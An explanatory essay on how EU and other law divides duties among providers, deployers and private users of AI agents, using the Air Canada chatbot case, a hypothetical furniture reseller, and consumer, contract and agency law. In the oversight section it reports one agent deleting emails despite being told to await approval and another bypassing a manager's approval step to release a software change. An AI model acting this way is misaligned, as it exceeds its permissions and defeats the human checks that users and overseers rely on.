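# Where the line between user and deployer should fall for agentic AI

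## Providers, deployers and users, and what changes when software acts

Laws on artificial intelligence assign duties by role. In the European Union's AI Act, the company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name is the "provider", and an organisation that uses the system under its own authority is the "deployer". Both have duties, while a person who uses the same system privately is a user and has few or none.

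That division worked reasonably well while software returned text or scores and people decided what to do with them. It fits AI agents less well. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools over several steps, with limited human involvement. A private person can use one to buy, sell, write to strangers and change other people's computer systems. Whether such a person should remain only a user in law, or take on some of a deployer's duties, depends largely on what they can control.

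A dispute over an airline ticket shows the roles clearly. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Ontario and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate if they submitted their ticket within ninety days of its issue. The reply also linked to a page with the opposite rule, which allowed no discount after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets, flew and applied for the refund, which Air Canada refused. According to Business Law Today, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot.

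In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, found for Moffatt on his claim of negligent misrepresentation. The claim required that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance cost him money. Air Canada argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The damages were $650.88 (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

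The decision carries little legal authority. It creates no precedent, as CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability* pointed out, and the chatbot was not a modern AI system. According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, the airline had developed it before generative AI became available, and the tribunal heard no evidence about how it worked. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), regretted that the tribunal explained so little of why the airline was negligent, and suggested that Air Canada might have defended itself by showing how it trained and tested the software. The principle behind the decision is much older. In 1972 a US appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had made.

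The case is still useful because the company that controlled the chatbot was so plainly the one responsible for it. Air Canada chose to put the chatbot on its site, and it could check the answers against its own policy, correct them, and refund the money. Moffatt could only ask. One lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks* read the decision as resting on the view that the airline was better placed than its customer to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Her colleague expected more difficulty where one company develops a tool and others use it further along the supply chain. Agents are normally supplied this way.

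### The parties behind an agent

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the fullest list of the parties involved, drawing on the views of more than twenty lawyers, academics and officials. The model developer trains the underlying general-purpose model and supplies it to others, often through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software call the model. Tool suppliers provide services the agent can use, such as web search, payments or a database connection. A vendor assembles the model and tools into a finished agent, a role the paper splits between firms that run agent-building platforms and firms that build on them. A deploying organisation puts the agent to work for its own purposes. A user gives the agent goals and relies on its actions. Third parties neither supplied the agent nor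 chose to use it, but are affected by it.

For example, HubSpot, which sells business software, lets customers create agents by filling in templates. OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot supplies the platform and connections, and the customer decides what triggers the agent and whether a person must approve its actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of thirty widely used agents, describes the result as a joint product that neither side fully controls. HubSpot cannot foresee everything customers will use their agents for, and customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

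Roles can also merge. OpenAI both develops the model behind ChatGPT Agent and supplies the finished agent, so it controls far more of what happens than HubSpot does. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, is at the other extreme. Anyone can install it, and by default it has broad access to the device it runs on. When a private person installs it and connects an email account, no deploying organisation is involved. That person chooses the tools, the data and how freely the agent can act, which in a company would be the work of several departments.

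The AI Act names only some of these parties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) lists the Act's three roles as providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. A firm that only supplies a tool has none of these roles, and neither does a person using an agent at home.

Knowledge, like control, is spread along the supply chain. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a safeguard built into one of those models reaches many agents. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that some risks, such as the generation of prohibited content, are best dealt with in the model, but they point out that its developer cannot fully anticipate what will go wrong once someone else connects it to particular tools in a particular setting. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users, by contrast,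 best understand how they will use a system but may not know about limitations that others discovered earlier in the chain.

### From answering to acting

An agent and a chatbot may run on the same language model but differ in the software around it and what that software allows the model to do. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), by the DRCF, the joint forum of four UK regulators, describes three capabilities: planning, tool use and memory. An agent plans and acts in a loop until the task is done. Being able to search the web isn't enough to make a system an agent, since many chatbots can do that too.

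Suppose Moffatt had used his own AI agent and told it to get him to the funeral by Friday for under a thousand dollars and to claim any available discount. The model first breaks this goal into tasks: finding flights, comparing fares, reading the airline's policy, booking, and filing the claim. For each task, it produces a request that ordinary software carries out, for instance by opening a web page or querying a booking system. The results go back to the model, which revises the plan if, for example, the cheapest flight has sold out. After this research, the agent accepts the airline's terms, pays with a stored card, and submits a form stating who has died and how Moffatt is related to her. It may keep a record of all this for the next trip.

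When the real chatbot got the policy wrong, nothing happened until Moffatt believed the answer and bought a ticket. Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they produce, whereas agents can cause it directly. If the imagined agent misreads the policy, it spends the money before anyone has relied on its answer. If it enters a false statement on the claim form, the airline receives bad information from Moffatt's machine, which puts him in the position Air Canada occupied in 2024.

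An agent gives a private person some of the powers of an organisation. Companies have always been able to spend money, make statements and alter records in many places at once, through staff and systems whose individual steps nobody at the top sees. A private person could do little of this without hiring somebody. The DRCF describes household agents as a "delegation layer" between people and digital services. It warns of what it calls bundling, in which an agent may gather personal data, compare products, accept terms, pay and pass details to third parties almost simultaneously, without the user experiencing each step as a separate decision.

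The power of delegation depends on which accounts, data, payment limits and tools the user has allowed the agent to use. It also depends on how often the agent must stop and ask, which Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, call a design choice that the developer, the deployer or the user may make. A person who accepts a vendor's default settings has this power without having made much of a choice about it. An organisation such as a bank already has a compliance department, record-keeping systems and staff whose job is to notice when something looks wrong, and a person doesn't acquire these by using an agent.

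### Limits, sight and stopping

To oversee an agent, somebody must be able to set limits on it beforehand, see what it does, and stop it or undo what it has done. Air Canada could do all of this with its chatbot. The harder cases depend on who can do these things with an agent.

A user can limit an agent by telling it to ask before acting or, more reliably, by withholding the permissions it needs to act. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount the case of a security researcher at Meta who reported in February 2026 that her OpenClaw agent had deleted emails after she told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. If the agent had lacked permission to delete emails, the misunderstanding would have done no harm. Technical barriers can fail too. Members of the Singapore group heard of an agent that could not reach the manager who had to approve a software change, so it bypassed the approval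 step and released the change. Spending caps and narrow permissions are still the most dependable limits a private person has, provided that the vendor offers them.

People need a record to see what an agent does. Agents can produce a running explanation of their reasoning, but IMDA cautions that these explanations may not accurately represent how the model reached a decision. A log of actions kept by the surrounding software is better evidence, but in a finished product the vendor decides how much of it the user can see. The Singapore group accepted that meaningful human review becomes harder to sustain as agents work faster and on more complicated tasks, and considered an arrangement in which people authorise significant decisions and only monitor routine ones.

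Stopping an agent and undoing what it has done depend on different people. A user can often halt an agent in the middle of a task, if the user notices in time, but reversing a completed purchase usually takes the seller's cooperation. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods while its staff review the purchases once a week. The company can protect itself by writing a right to cancel within the week into its contracts. Private buyers rarely get to set such terms. Some acts, such as sending an email that discloses a secret, are irreversible.

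One party rarely holds all of these abilities. The DRCF outlines a division of labour in which model developers build the basic tools for monitoring and emergency shutdown, the firms that build agents adapt those tools to particular risks, and deployers handle day-to-day oversight. Where there is no deployer, that oversight falls to the user by default. Gardhouse and colleagues draw a warning from ordinary software in the United States, where suppliers have sometimes pushed risk management onto end users, with bad results when those users had no practical control.

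### Duties in advance and compensation afterwards

"Responsible" can mean two things in law, and the line between user and deployer need not fall in the same place for both. Regulatory duties apply whether or not anyone comes to harm, and public authorities enforce them. Under the AI Act, they include managing risks, declaring how accurate a system is, and providing for human oversight. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are those in listed sensitive uses or regulated products. Amendments that the EU adopted in June 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The United Kingdom relies mainly on its existing regulators. In the DRCF's example of a shop that runs an AI assistant for its customers, one agent could fall under data protection, financial, online safety, and consumer and competition law, and all of the resulting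 duties would fall on a firm.

Civil liability applies after harm has occurred, when an injured person seeks compensation. Moffatt's case against Air Canada was of this kind, and no authority fined the airline. In negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a loss that was not too remote. Strict liability requires no proof of fault. Contracts can settle in advance who bears a loss, but ordinarily only between the parties who signed them, so an agreement between a vendor and a user does not help a stranger whom the agent harms. National Magazine noted that Canadian courts had not yet decided whether an AI developer owes a duty of care to a consumer with whom it has no contract.

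Giving a private user a duty in advance makes sense only if they can perform it, so someone who cannot see an agent's log should not have a duty to review it. Compensation concerns who should bear a loss that has already happened, and a court may put some of that loss on a person who chose to start the agent, even if they had few means of preventing the harm. The AI Act exempts people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity from deployer duties, but this exemption does not by itself protect them from a negligence claim.

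Regulatory duties still matter to compensation in practice. Members of the Singapore group worried that claimants would struggle to prove which party in the chain had caused the harm, and some doubted that it would always be possible to find out. The obvious remedy is to keep records of what the agent does, but someone must do so before a dispute begins. If no regulation requires anyone to keep them, a third party's right to compensation may be of little use.

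## The European Union's rule: authority over the system and professional purpose

Under Article 3(4) of the AI Act, a deployer is a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", except where the use is part of "a personal non-professional activity". A deployer must therefore meet both a test of authority and a test of purpose. Size is irrelevant, so a freelance translator can be a deployer just as a bank can. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act left this definition unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

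The Act does not define "authority". Recital 13 of its preamble repeats the definition of a deployer almost word for word and adds only that using a system may affect people other than the deployer.

### Running a system and being served by one

Fischer (2025), in *Who is a deployer within the meaning of the European AI Regulation*, argues that when a bank puts a chatbot on its website and a customer asks it a question, only the bank uses the chatbot in the Act's sense. The bank controls how the chatbot responds, while the customer can only ask questions and enjoy the results. On this reading, Jake Moffatt was not a deployer of Air Canada's chatbot. The private purpose of his trip was irrelevant, and a consultant asking the same chatbot about a business flight would not have been a deployer either.

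Fabiano (2025), in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, defines authority more fully as the power to decide whether, when and how to use a system, including setting the parameters of its use and the policies around it. The most official account is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July. They explain Article 50, the Act's rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI or its output, but also cover who counts as a deployer. For the Commission, authority means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used. It does not necessarily require technical control, as long as the deployer decides what the system is for and how to use it. A company that commissions an advertisement but has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. The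 guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

All three accounts leave the bank's customer outside the definition, but they fit less well when a person sets up an AI agent. In the imagined case where Moffatt sent his own agent, he would have decided to use it and set its goal, budget and permissions. An article in Tech Policy Press describes agents whose users set a spending limit or a list of approved services. It also describes a further stage at which a European digital identity wallet could carry proof of what the agent may do, up to what amount and for how long, so that other parties could check it. Someone who issues such a mandate seems to have authority over the agent. Moffatt could not have altered the underlying model, but most businesses that deploy agents can't either, and the Commission does not require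 it.

Many people accept a vendor's defaults and type a sentence, which looks more like talking to the bank's chatbot. The European Commission's treatment of image generators suggests that even this counts as using a system under one's own authority. Under the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a person who makes deep fakes and posts them on social media in a personal capacity is exempt, but a person who does the same for regular income is a deployer. Both have the same control over the image generator and differ only in purpose. If typing a description into a generator is enough, telling an agent to book a flight should be too.

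For agents, the authority test excludes very few people, namely those who are talking to somebody else's system. Almost anyone who runs an agent from their own account passes it, and only a private purpose keeps them from being deployers. Purpose is a poor guide to who can oversee an agent. If two neighbours run the same product with the same spending cap, log and stop button, one to manage a household and the other to manage a one-person shop, only the shopkeeper is a deployer.

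### How "user" became "deployer"

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 called this party the "user". In June 2023 the Parliament changed the word to "deployer" but kept the substance of the definition (European Parliament, 2024). Yesiltuna (2026) found one justification in the legislative records, which was that people who work in AI say "deployer" and that "user" would overlap with other laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Yesiltuna considers this accurate but incomplete. The GDPR does not define "user" and mentions the word only three times, all in its recitals. The likelier source of confusion was product law, where the rules on medical devices and machinery already used the term.

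There was also a practical reason to want a narrower word. The Parliament's environment and health committee pointed out that in a hospital the doctor uses the system and the patient receives its results, and it proposed calling the patient an "end recipient". Other proposals offered "end user" and "AI subject". The Parliament settled on "affected person" for anyone subject to an AI system or otherwise affected by it, and the final Act applies to affected persons in the EU. The Act defines no role for a person who runs a system privately and mentions that person only as an exception in Article 3(4).

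All 24 language versions of the Act are equally authentic, and some are clearer than the English. The Dutch term for deployer, *gebruiksverantwoordelijke*, means roughly "the one responsible for use". It follows the form of the Dutch word for a data controller, the party responsible for personal data under the GDPR. The Spanish *responsable del despliegue* is similar. Both terms fit the Commission's view that authority means taking responsibility.

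The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, handled private use differently. In October 2022 its fourth compromise draft added a rule on the Act's scope that exempted private, non-professional users from every obligation except the transparency duties. The version that went to ministers in December, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), also removed the private-use exception from the definition of "user". A private person was therefore still a "user" under that text, free of most duties but required to label any deep fake they made.

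The final Act combines the two approaches. It uses the Parliament's definition, which has the exception built in, and the Council's scope rule, now Article 2(10), but omits the words that preserved the transparency duties. As a result, it exempts private people twice, in slightly different language, and also exempts them from labelling deep fakes.

### "Personal" and "purely personal"

Article 3(4) refers to a "personal non-professional activity" and Article 2(10) to a "purely personal non-professional activity". The word "purely" could matter to someone with mixed purposes, such as a teacher who has one agent answering both family messages and enquiries about paid tutoring.

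Read literally, the stricter wording in Article 2(10) has no effect. That article exempts certain deployers from their obligations, but anyone within the exception in Article 3(4) is not a deployer and needs no exemption. The looser wording in Article 3(4) would then decide every case. The European Commission reaches much the same result for a different reason. Its guidelines interpret "purely" to mean that a person must be acting in a capacity that is both personal and non-professional. Article 3(4) already requires both, so on the Commission's reading the two provisions have the same scope.

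The exemption covers only activity that is both personal and non-professional, which affects unpaid work. A sports club's volunteer treasurer who uses an agent to chase late subscriptions is acting neither professionally nor personally, and so is probably outside the exemption. The club would be the more natural deployer, since the treasurer acts on its behalf. The Commission applies the same logic to companies, where employees who follow their employer's instructions are not separate deployers.

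The teacher's position is harder to settle. Both provisions depend on the activity rather than the person or the product, so the same agent can make the teacher a deployer for one message and a private user for the next. That distinction worked tolerably well when each use of a system was a separate question and answer, but it is difficult to apply to an agent that runs all day with one inbox and one memory. A court could read "purely" literally and hold that mixed use loses the exemption altogether. The Court of Justice has already relied on that word in data protection law.

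### Regular income, public posts and the household exemption

The European Commission's guidelines treat an activity as professional if people "gain an economic benefit on a regular basis" from it, or if it otherwise belongs to a business, trade, occupation or freelance work. They do not specify an amount or frequency. They give three examples of exempt use: deep fakes of members of one's own household; text generated in a personal capacity, such as a student's homework; and deep fakes that an individual makes in a personal capacity and spreads on social media.

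The last example is surprising because a social media post may reach a very large audience. For the Commission, publicity does not make an activity professional. The exemption does not extend to providers. Someone who makes a Christmas card with deep fakes of the family need not label it, but the provider of the image generator must still mark the output in a machine-detectable form. In its questions and answers, the Commission says such use is outside the scope of the Act. Its guidelines state more precisely that private users are free of deployer duties, while the system remains within the Act.

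Data protection law draws the line elsewhere. The GDPR does not apply to a natural person who handles personal data in the course of "a purely personal or household activity". The Court of Justice read those words narrowly when it interpreted the directive that preceded the GDPR.

In *Lindqvist* (C-101/01), decided in 2003, a volunteer in a Swedish parish had used her home computer to make web pages about herself and her parish colleagues. The pages included names, some telephone numbers and the news that one colleague had injured her foot. The Court held that the exemption covered only activities in the course of private or family life. Publishing data on the internet, where an indefinite number of people could see it, clearly fell outside the exemption, even though she was not running a business.

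*Ryneš* (C-212/13), decided in 2014, concerned a Czech man who had fixed a camera under the eaves of his house after attacks on his home. It filmed his own entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. When someone broke a window, the recordings helped identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the filming. The Court noted that the directive exempted only "purely" personal or household activities, not all personal ones. A camera that covered even part of a public space was directed outwards from the private setting, so it did not qualify. The man's interest in protecting his family and property could still weigh in favour of finding the filming lawful.

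On the European Commission's reading, a person who posts a deep fake of a neighbour has no labelling duty under the AI Act. But that person is very likely a data controller under the GDPR, who needs a lawful basis for using the neighbour's likeness and must answer the neighbour's objections. The Commission accepts this, noting that the exemption does not affect other EU and national law.

The Court might follow *Lindqvist* if a case about a public deep fake came before it under the AI Act. Article 2(10) contains the word "purely", which the Court relied on in *Ryneš*, and Article 50 aims to reduce deception and impersonation, which a popular private account can cause as easily as a company. The drafting history supports the opposite conclusion, because the Council's text would have made private people label their deep fakes and the final text does not include that requirement. The definition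 in Article 3(4) also lacks the word "purely". The text seems to favour the Commission's position, though a court more interested in the purpose of Article 50 could disagree.

Whichever way that goes, the GDPR cases already matter to people who run agents, because much of what agents do involves people outside the household. The GDPR's preamble gives correspondence and keeping addresses as examples of household activity, so using an agent to send wedding invitations should be exempt. Using one to compile and publish reviews that name local tradespeople is much closer to Lindqvist's web pages, and the person doing so could have substantial duties under data protection law but none under the AI Act.

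### What a deployer has to do

Most of the duties that people associate with deployers are in Article 26, and they apply only to high-risk systems. A deployer of such a system must:

- use it according to the provider's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to carry it out
- monitor how it operates, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and report serious incidents
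- keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months
- tell workers before using it in their workplace, and tell people when it makes or helps to make decisions about them.

Article 27 also requires certain deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. This duty generally applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and those who use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

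Article 26 partly adjusts a deployer's duties to what the deployer can do. Deployers have to keep logs only if they control them, and have to check input data only as far as they control it. The definition of a deployer doesn't adjust in this way. Of two people with equal control over a system, one can be a deployer and the other not, because only one earns a living from the activity. The duty to appoint trained overseers also assumes an organisation with staff, which is a fair argument against applying Article 26 to households in its current form.

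Most agents are not high-risk systems, because the sensitive uses that the Act lists do not include tasks such as booking travel, sorting email, buying groceries or writing software. Deployers of these agents have a general duty concerning staff knowledge of AI, and their only specific duties under the Act are in two paragraphs of Article 50. Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people when they use a system that infers emotions, or sorts people into categories, from biometric data. Article 50(4) requires them to label deep fakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. An agent that answers a shop's customers or orders its stock would normally trigger neither requirement.

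Some professionals may not expect the rule on text to apply to them. It does not apply if a person has reviewed the text or exercises editorial control over it, and someone takes editorial responsibility for its publication. The European Commission expects someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance, and checking the spelling is not enough. A political consultant whose agent researches, writes and posts a daily briefing that nobody reads first does not qualify for the exemption. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, although authorities can take the size of a small firm into account.

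### The dates now in force

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Article 26. The Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to the Council of the European Union (2026). The law firm Cooley reports that it was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the old deadline of 2 August. Stand-alone high-risk systems and those embedded in products now have separate deadlines, as Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, explains. Article 50, by contrast, has applied since 2 August 2026, with a short grace period for marking the output of older systems.

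| Duty | Who bears it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, Article 50(1) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it, Article 50(2) | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August |
| Disclose emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, Article 50(3) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
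| Label deep fakes and certain published text, Article 50(4) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Oversee, monitor and keep logs for stand-alone high-risk systems, Article 26 | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for high-risk systems embedded in products, Article 26 | Deployer | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, no deployer of an agent in the EU has an oversight duty in force under Article 26, so the exemption for private people currently frees them from little beyond labelling duties.

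It will exempt them from more duties once the high-risk rules apply. Recruitment is one of the listed uses. Suppose that in 2028 a nursery and a couple with a new baby both use an agent, sold for screening job applicants, to choose a childminder. The nursery will have to assign a competent person to oversee the agent, keep the logs, and tell applicants that an AI system is helping to decide. The couple are not running a business and earn nothing from the choice, so they will probably have none of these duties. An applicant whom the agent wrongly rejects is in the same position either way, except that the nursery's applicant will know an AI system was involved.

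### How the Act reaches agents

The Act has no separate category for agents, and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* says the Act does not need one. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model, and because it usually has an interface it will also be an AI system. The existing definitions of both are therefore sufficient, and the existing rules apply. The Commission highlights the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may require safeguards in an agent's design. It calls its views on agents preliminary.

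This settles that the Act covers agents, but it remains unclear whether the Act's roles suit them. The Commission's answer concerns the rules for systems and models, and does not cover the person who gives an agent its goals. Gardhouse and colleagues are less confident, and argue that a law written before agents were widely used faces significant obstacles in governing them. One difficulty is that when a private user is exempt from the deployer's duties, those duties do not pass to anyone else. An agent's provider is not necessarily its deployer, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes, so the agent may have no deployer.

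That leaves the provider, where the European Commission has gone further than the text of Article 50(1). The article requires providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with AI. The Commission's guidelines apply this requirement to agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate or buy things. Providers must build these agents to reveal that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. A provider that cannot tell in advance whether an agent will interact with people should design it to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The guidelines exclude exchanges between machines that are not meant to reach a person.

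If Moffatt's imagined agent had emailed Air Canada's refunds staff, it would have had to disclose that it was an AI system acting for him, but not if it had only submitted a form that other software processed. This rule protects strangers without requiring anything of the user, which is sensible because the provider can build the disclosure in once for everybody. The stranger learns whom to complain to, but the rule does not limit what the agent does or require anybody to watch it.

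The arrangement depends on there being an identifiable provider. Article 50 applies to free and open-source agents, but according to the guidelines it does not apply to suppliers of open-source components that are not complete AI systems. A private person who assembles an agent from such components may have no provider to rely on, and may even be the provider. The Act's definition of a provider includes a natural person who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name, and "putting into service" includes supplying it for one's own use. Article 2(10) would not help, because it exempts private people only from the obligations of deployers.

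The Commission's example of someone who builds a system for their own use is a company or a public authority, and it is unclear what it would mean for a hobbyist to run a home-made script under their "own name or trademark". Regulators are unlikely to pursue hobbyists. On a literal reading, though, a person who builds an agent at home to write to strangers could have a duty to make it identify itself, while a neighbour who pays for a finished agent and gives it the same instructions has no such duty.

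## An individual whose agent buys and sells

Most people will pay for a finished agent rather than build their own, and some will use it to make money. Suppose Marta, who lives in Lisbon, is moving to a smaller flat in March. She subscribes to a consumer agent for €20 a month and connects it to her account on an online marketplace that allows agents, though some do not. She gives it a card with a limit of €400 a month, at first to pay for delivery vans. The agent writes the listings, answers buyers and haggles, down to a minimum price Marta sets for each item. She can read a log of its actions and stop it from her phone.

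By the end of April the agent has sold eight pieces of furniture for €640. Marta paid about €2,400 for them over the years. In May she notices an underpriced chair, and the agent buys it for €40 and sells it for €95. From June she gives it a standing instruction to buy second-hand chairs within its limit and resell them at a profit. In a typical month it buys six chairs at an average of €50 and sells six at an average of €95. From the €570 in sales, Marta pays €300 for the chairs, €57 in marketplace fees, €60 for delivery and €20 for the subscription. She keeps €133 a month, or about €1,600 a year.

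| | March and April: her own furniture | May: one resale | From June: regular resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals the agent makes | 8 sales in two months | 1 purchase, 1 sale | 6 purchases and 6 sales a month |
| Result for Marta | €640 for furniture that cost €2,400 | €55 before fees | €133 a month after costs |
| Trader in EU consumer law | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Very likely |
| Deployer under the AI Act | No | Probably not | Yes, once the gain is regular |
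| Her controls | €400 limit, log, stop button | The same | The same |

Marta stops being a private user at some point in the summer, but the exact day is unclear because the European Commission's test of regular economic benefit sets no threshold. The €55 in May was a single gain. Her purpose changed with the June instruction, and by August three months of profit would make it hard to deny that the benefit was regular.

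Marta's controls did not change in June. If anything, the agent became harder to oversee, because it went from four deals a month to twelve, each with its own messages and haggling, and she had no extra time to read the log.

Her new status brings few duties under the AI Act apart from labelling. If the agent generates a photograph of a chair in a sunlit room that does not exist, she may have to label it, because the Act's definition of a deep fake covers objects and places as well as people. Her obligations under consumer law would be far greater, and courts have more experience drawing this kind of line there.

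### Who counts as a trader

The leading EU case is *Kamenova* (C-105/17). The Court of Justice of the European Union's *A person who publishes a number of sales advertisements on a website* (2018) describes how a consumer bought a second-hand watch on an online platform, found that it did not match its description, and told the seller, Evelina Kamenova, that he wished to withdraw from the contract. She refused to take the watch back. Bulgaria's consumer protection commission found that she had eight advertisements on the platform and fined her for omitting information that traders must give. The missing items included the buyer's right to withdraw and a reminder of the statutory guarantee (SCL, *CJEU Judgment on the Meaning of 'trader'*). Kamenova went to court, arguing that she was not a trader.

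EU law defines a trader as someone acting for purposes relating to their trade, business, craft or profession. The Court left the decision to the Bulgarian judges but gave them criteria to weigh, including whether the seller worked in an organised way, aimed to make a profit, knew more about the goods than the buyer, had to charge VAT, and had bought the goods to resell them. Recent Developments in European Consumer Law (2018), a blog by consumer-law scholars, notes that the list is neither exhaustive nor exclusive, so meeting one or more of the criteria does not decide the matter. Neither a profit motive nor several simultaneous listings was enough by itself.

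Marta sold eight pieces of furniture, the same number as Kamenova's advertisements, but she had bought them to live with and sold them at a loss. From June she buys one type of goods every month in order to resell them, and she makes a profit. A national court would very probably call her a trader.

The agent complicates some of these criteria. In 2018, prompt replies, uniform listings and well-researched prices suggested that a seller had put work into a business. Marta's agent provided all of them when she was only emptying her flat, and it may have known more about the furniture than the buyers did. Gough Square Chambers' *When online sellers become traders* reports that Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court in *Kamenova*, proposed looking at frequency, profit and the level of organisation. Organisation is now the least informative of these. Buying for resale is still good evidence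 that someone is a trader, because a person must decide to do it, or at least allow it.

*Kamenova* concerns consumer law, and a court interpreting the AI Act would not have to follow it. The two tests could also give different answers for someone who restores and sells one chair a month for a small gain. The regular economic benefit makes the activity professional under the Commission's guidelines, but a court applying *Kamenova* could weigh the small scale and lack of organisation and still call that person a private seller.

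The consumer-law test will probably outlast the directive it came from. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would repeal that directive and move its substance into a regulation. Parliament and Council have not yet taken positions, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The new rules would apply only twelve months after entering into force.

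### Whose contract it is

Marta's status matters much less to whether the agent's deals bind her. In the United States, the starting point is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has enacted. Section 14, as worded in the Minnesota Legislature's *Automated Transactions*, lets the parties' electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

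Section 14 establishes only that a contract can exist. Section 9 of the same statute ties the contract to a particular person by attributing an electronic record to someone if it was that person's act. The official comment treats an electronic agent as the tool of the person using it. Neither section distinguishes between private and commercial use. If Marta lived in Ohio, selling her old table in March would bind her just as much as selling a chair in July.

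The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a similar but more detailed text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. It binds nobody until a state enacts it. The published version, UNCITRAL (2025), covers any computer system that can act without a person's review or intervention. Under Article 7, the parties may agree on how to attribute the system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected outcome is not in itself a reason to deny that attribution.

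Article 8 is the individual's main protection. The other party may not rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose Marta's agent misplaces a decimal point and offers a €95 chair for €9.50, and an experienced dealer accepts at once. Marta could refuse to deliver. If the agent only haggles badly and sells the chair for €60, the sale stands, because a buyer has no reason to think €60 is a mistake.

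EU law is less clear. Busch (2026) argues in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that EU law assumes a human makes the purchasing decision. For example, a consumer ordering online must explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay, and it is unresolved whether an agent can do this for them. He wants legislators to settle whether such contracts are valid. The Digital Fairness Act proposal would leave that question to national law, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which helps merchants contest disputed card payments.

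### Agency law without a legal person

American lawyers also turn to agency law, which governs when one person's acts bind another, called the principal. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to apply its categories to AI agents. Actual authority comes from what the principal communicates to the agent. Marta can grant it expressly through instructions and permission settings, or by implication if she repeatedly lets a certain kind of purchase pass. Apparent authority exists when something the principal did leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent may act. A principal may also ratify an unauthorised act by knowingly accepting its benefit.

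Suppose that in August the agent, told to buy chairs, pays €280 for a grandfather clock. Marta gave it no actual authority to do so. But the order came from her marketplace account, which has months of completed purchases, so the seller can reasonably argue that the agent had apparent authority. If Marta then sells the clock for €350 and keeps the money, she has probably ratified the purchase.

The analogy to a human buyer is limited because software is not a legal person and cannot consent to act for Marta. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a widely cited summary of US case law, requires an agent to consent, and one of its comments describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A human buyer who ignored Marta's instructions might have to compensate her, and if the purchase did not bind her, the seller could pursue the buyer instead. Software has no money and cannot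 be sued, so the loss stays with Marta or the seller unless one of them has a claim against the vendor.

The outcome also depends on whether a court treats the software as a tool or as something like an agent. A tool has no scope of authority, so Marta's private instruction to buy only chairs would not affect the seller. If agency rules apply by analogy, a seller who knew about the instruction could not hold her to the clock purchase. She would then benefit from an agent that showed each seller what it was allowed to buy. Frankfurt Kurnit considers these consumer-side questions unsettled.

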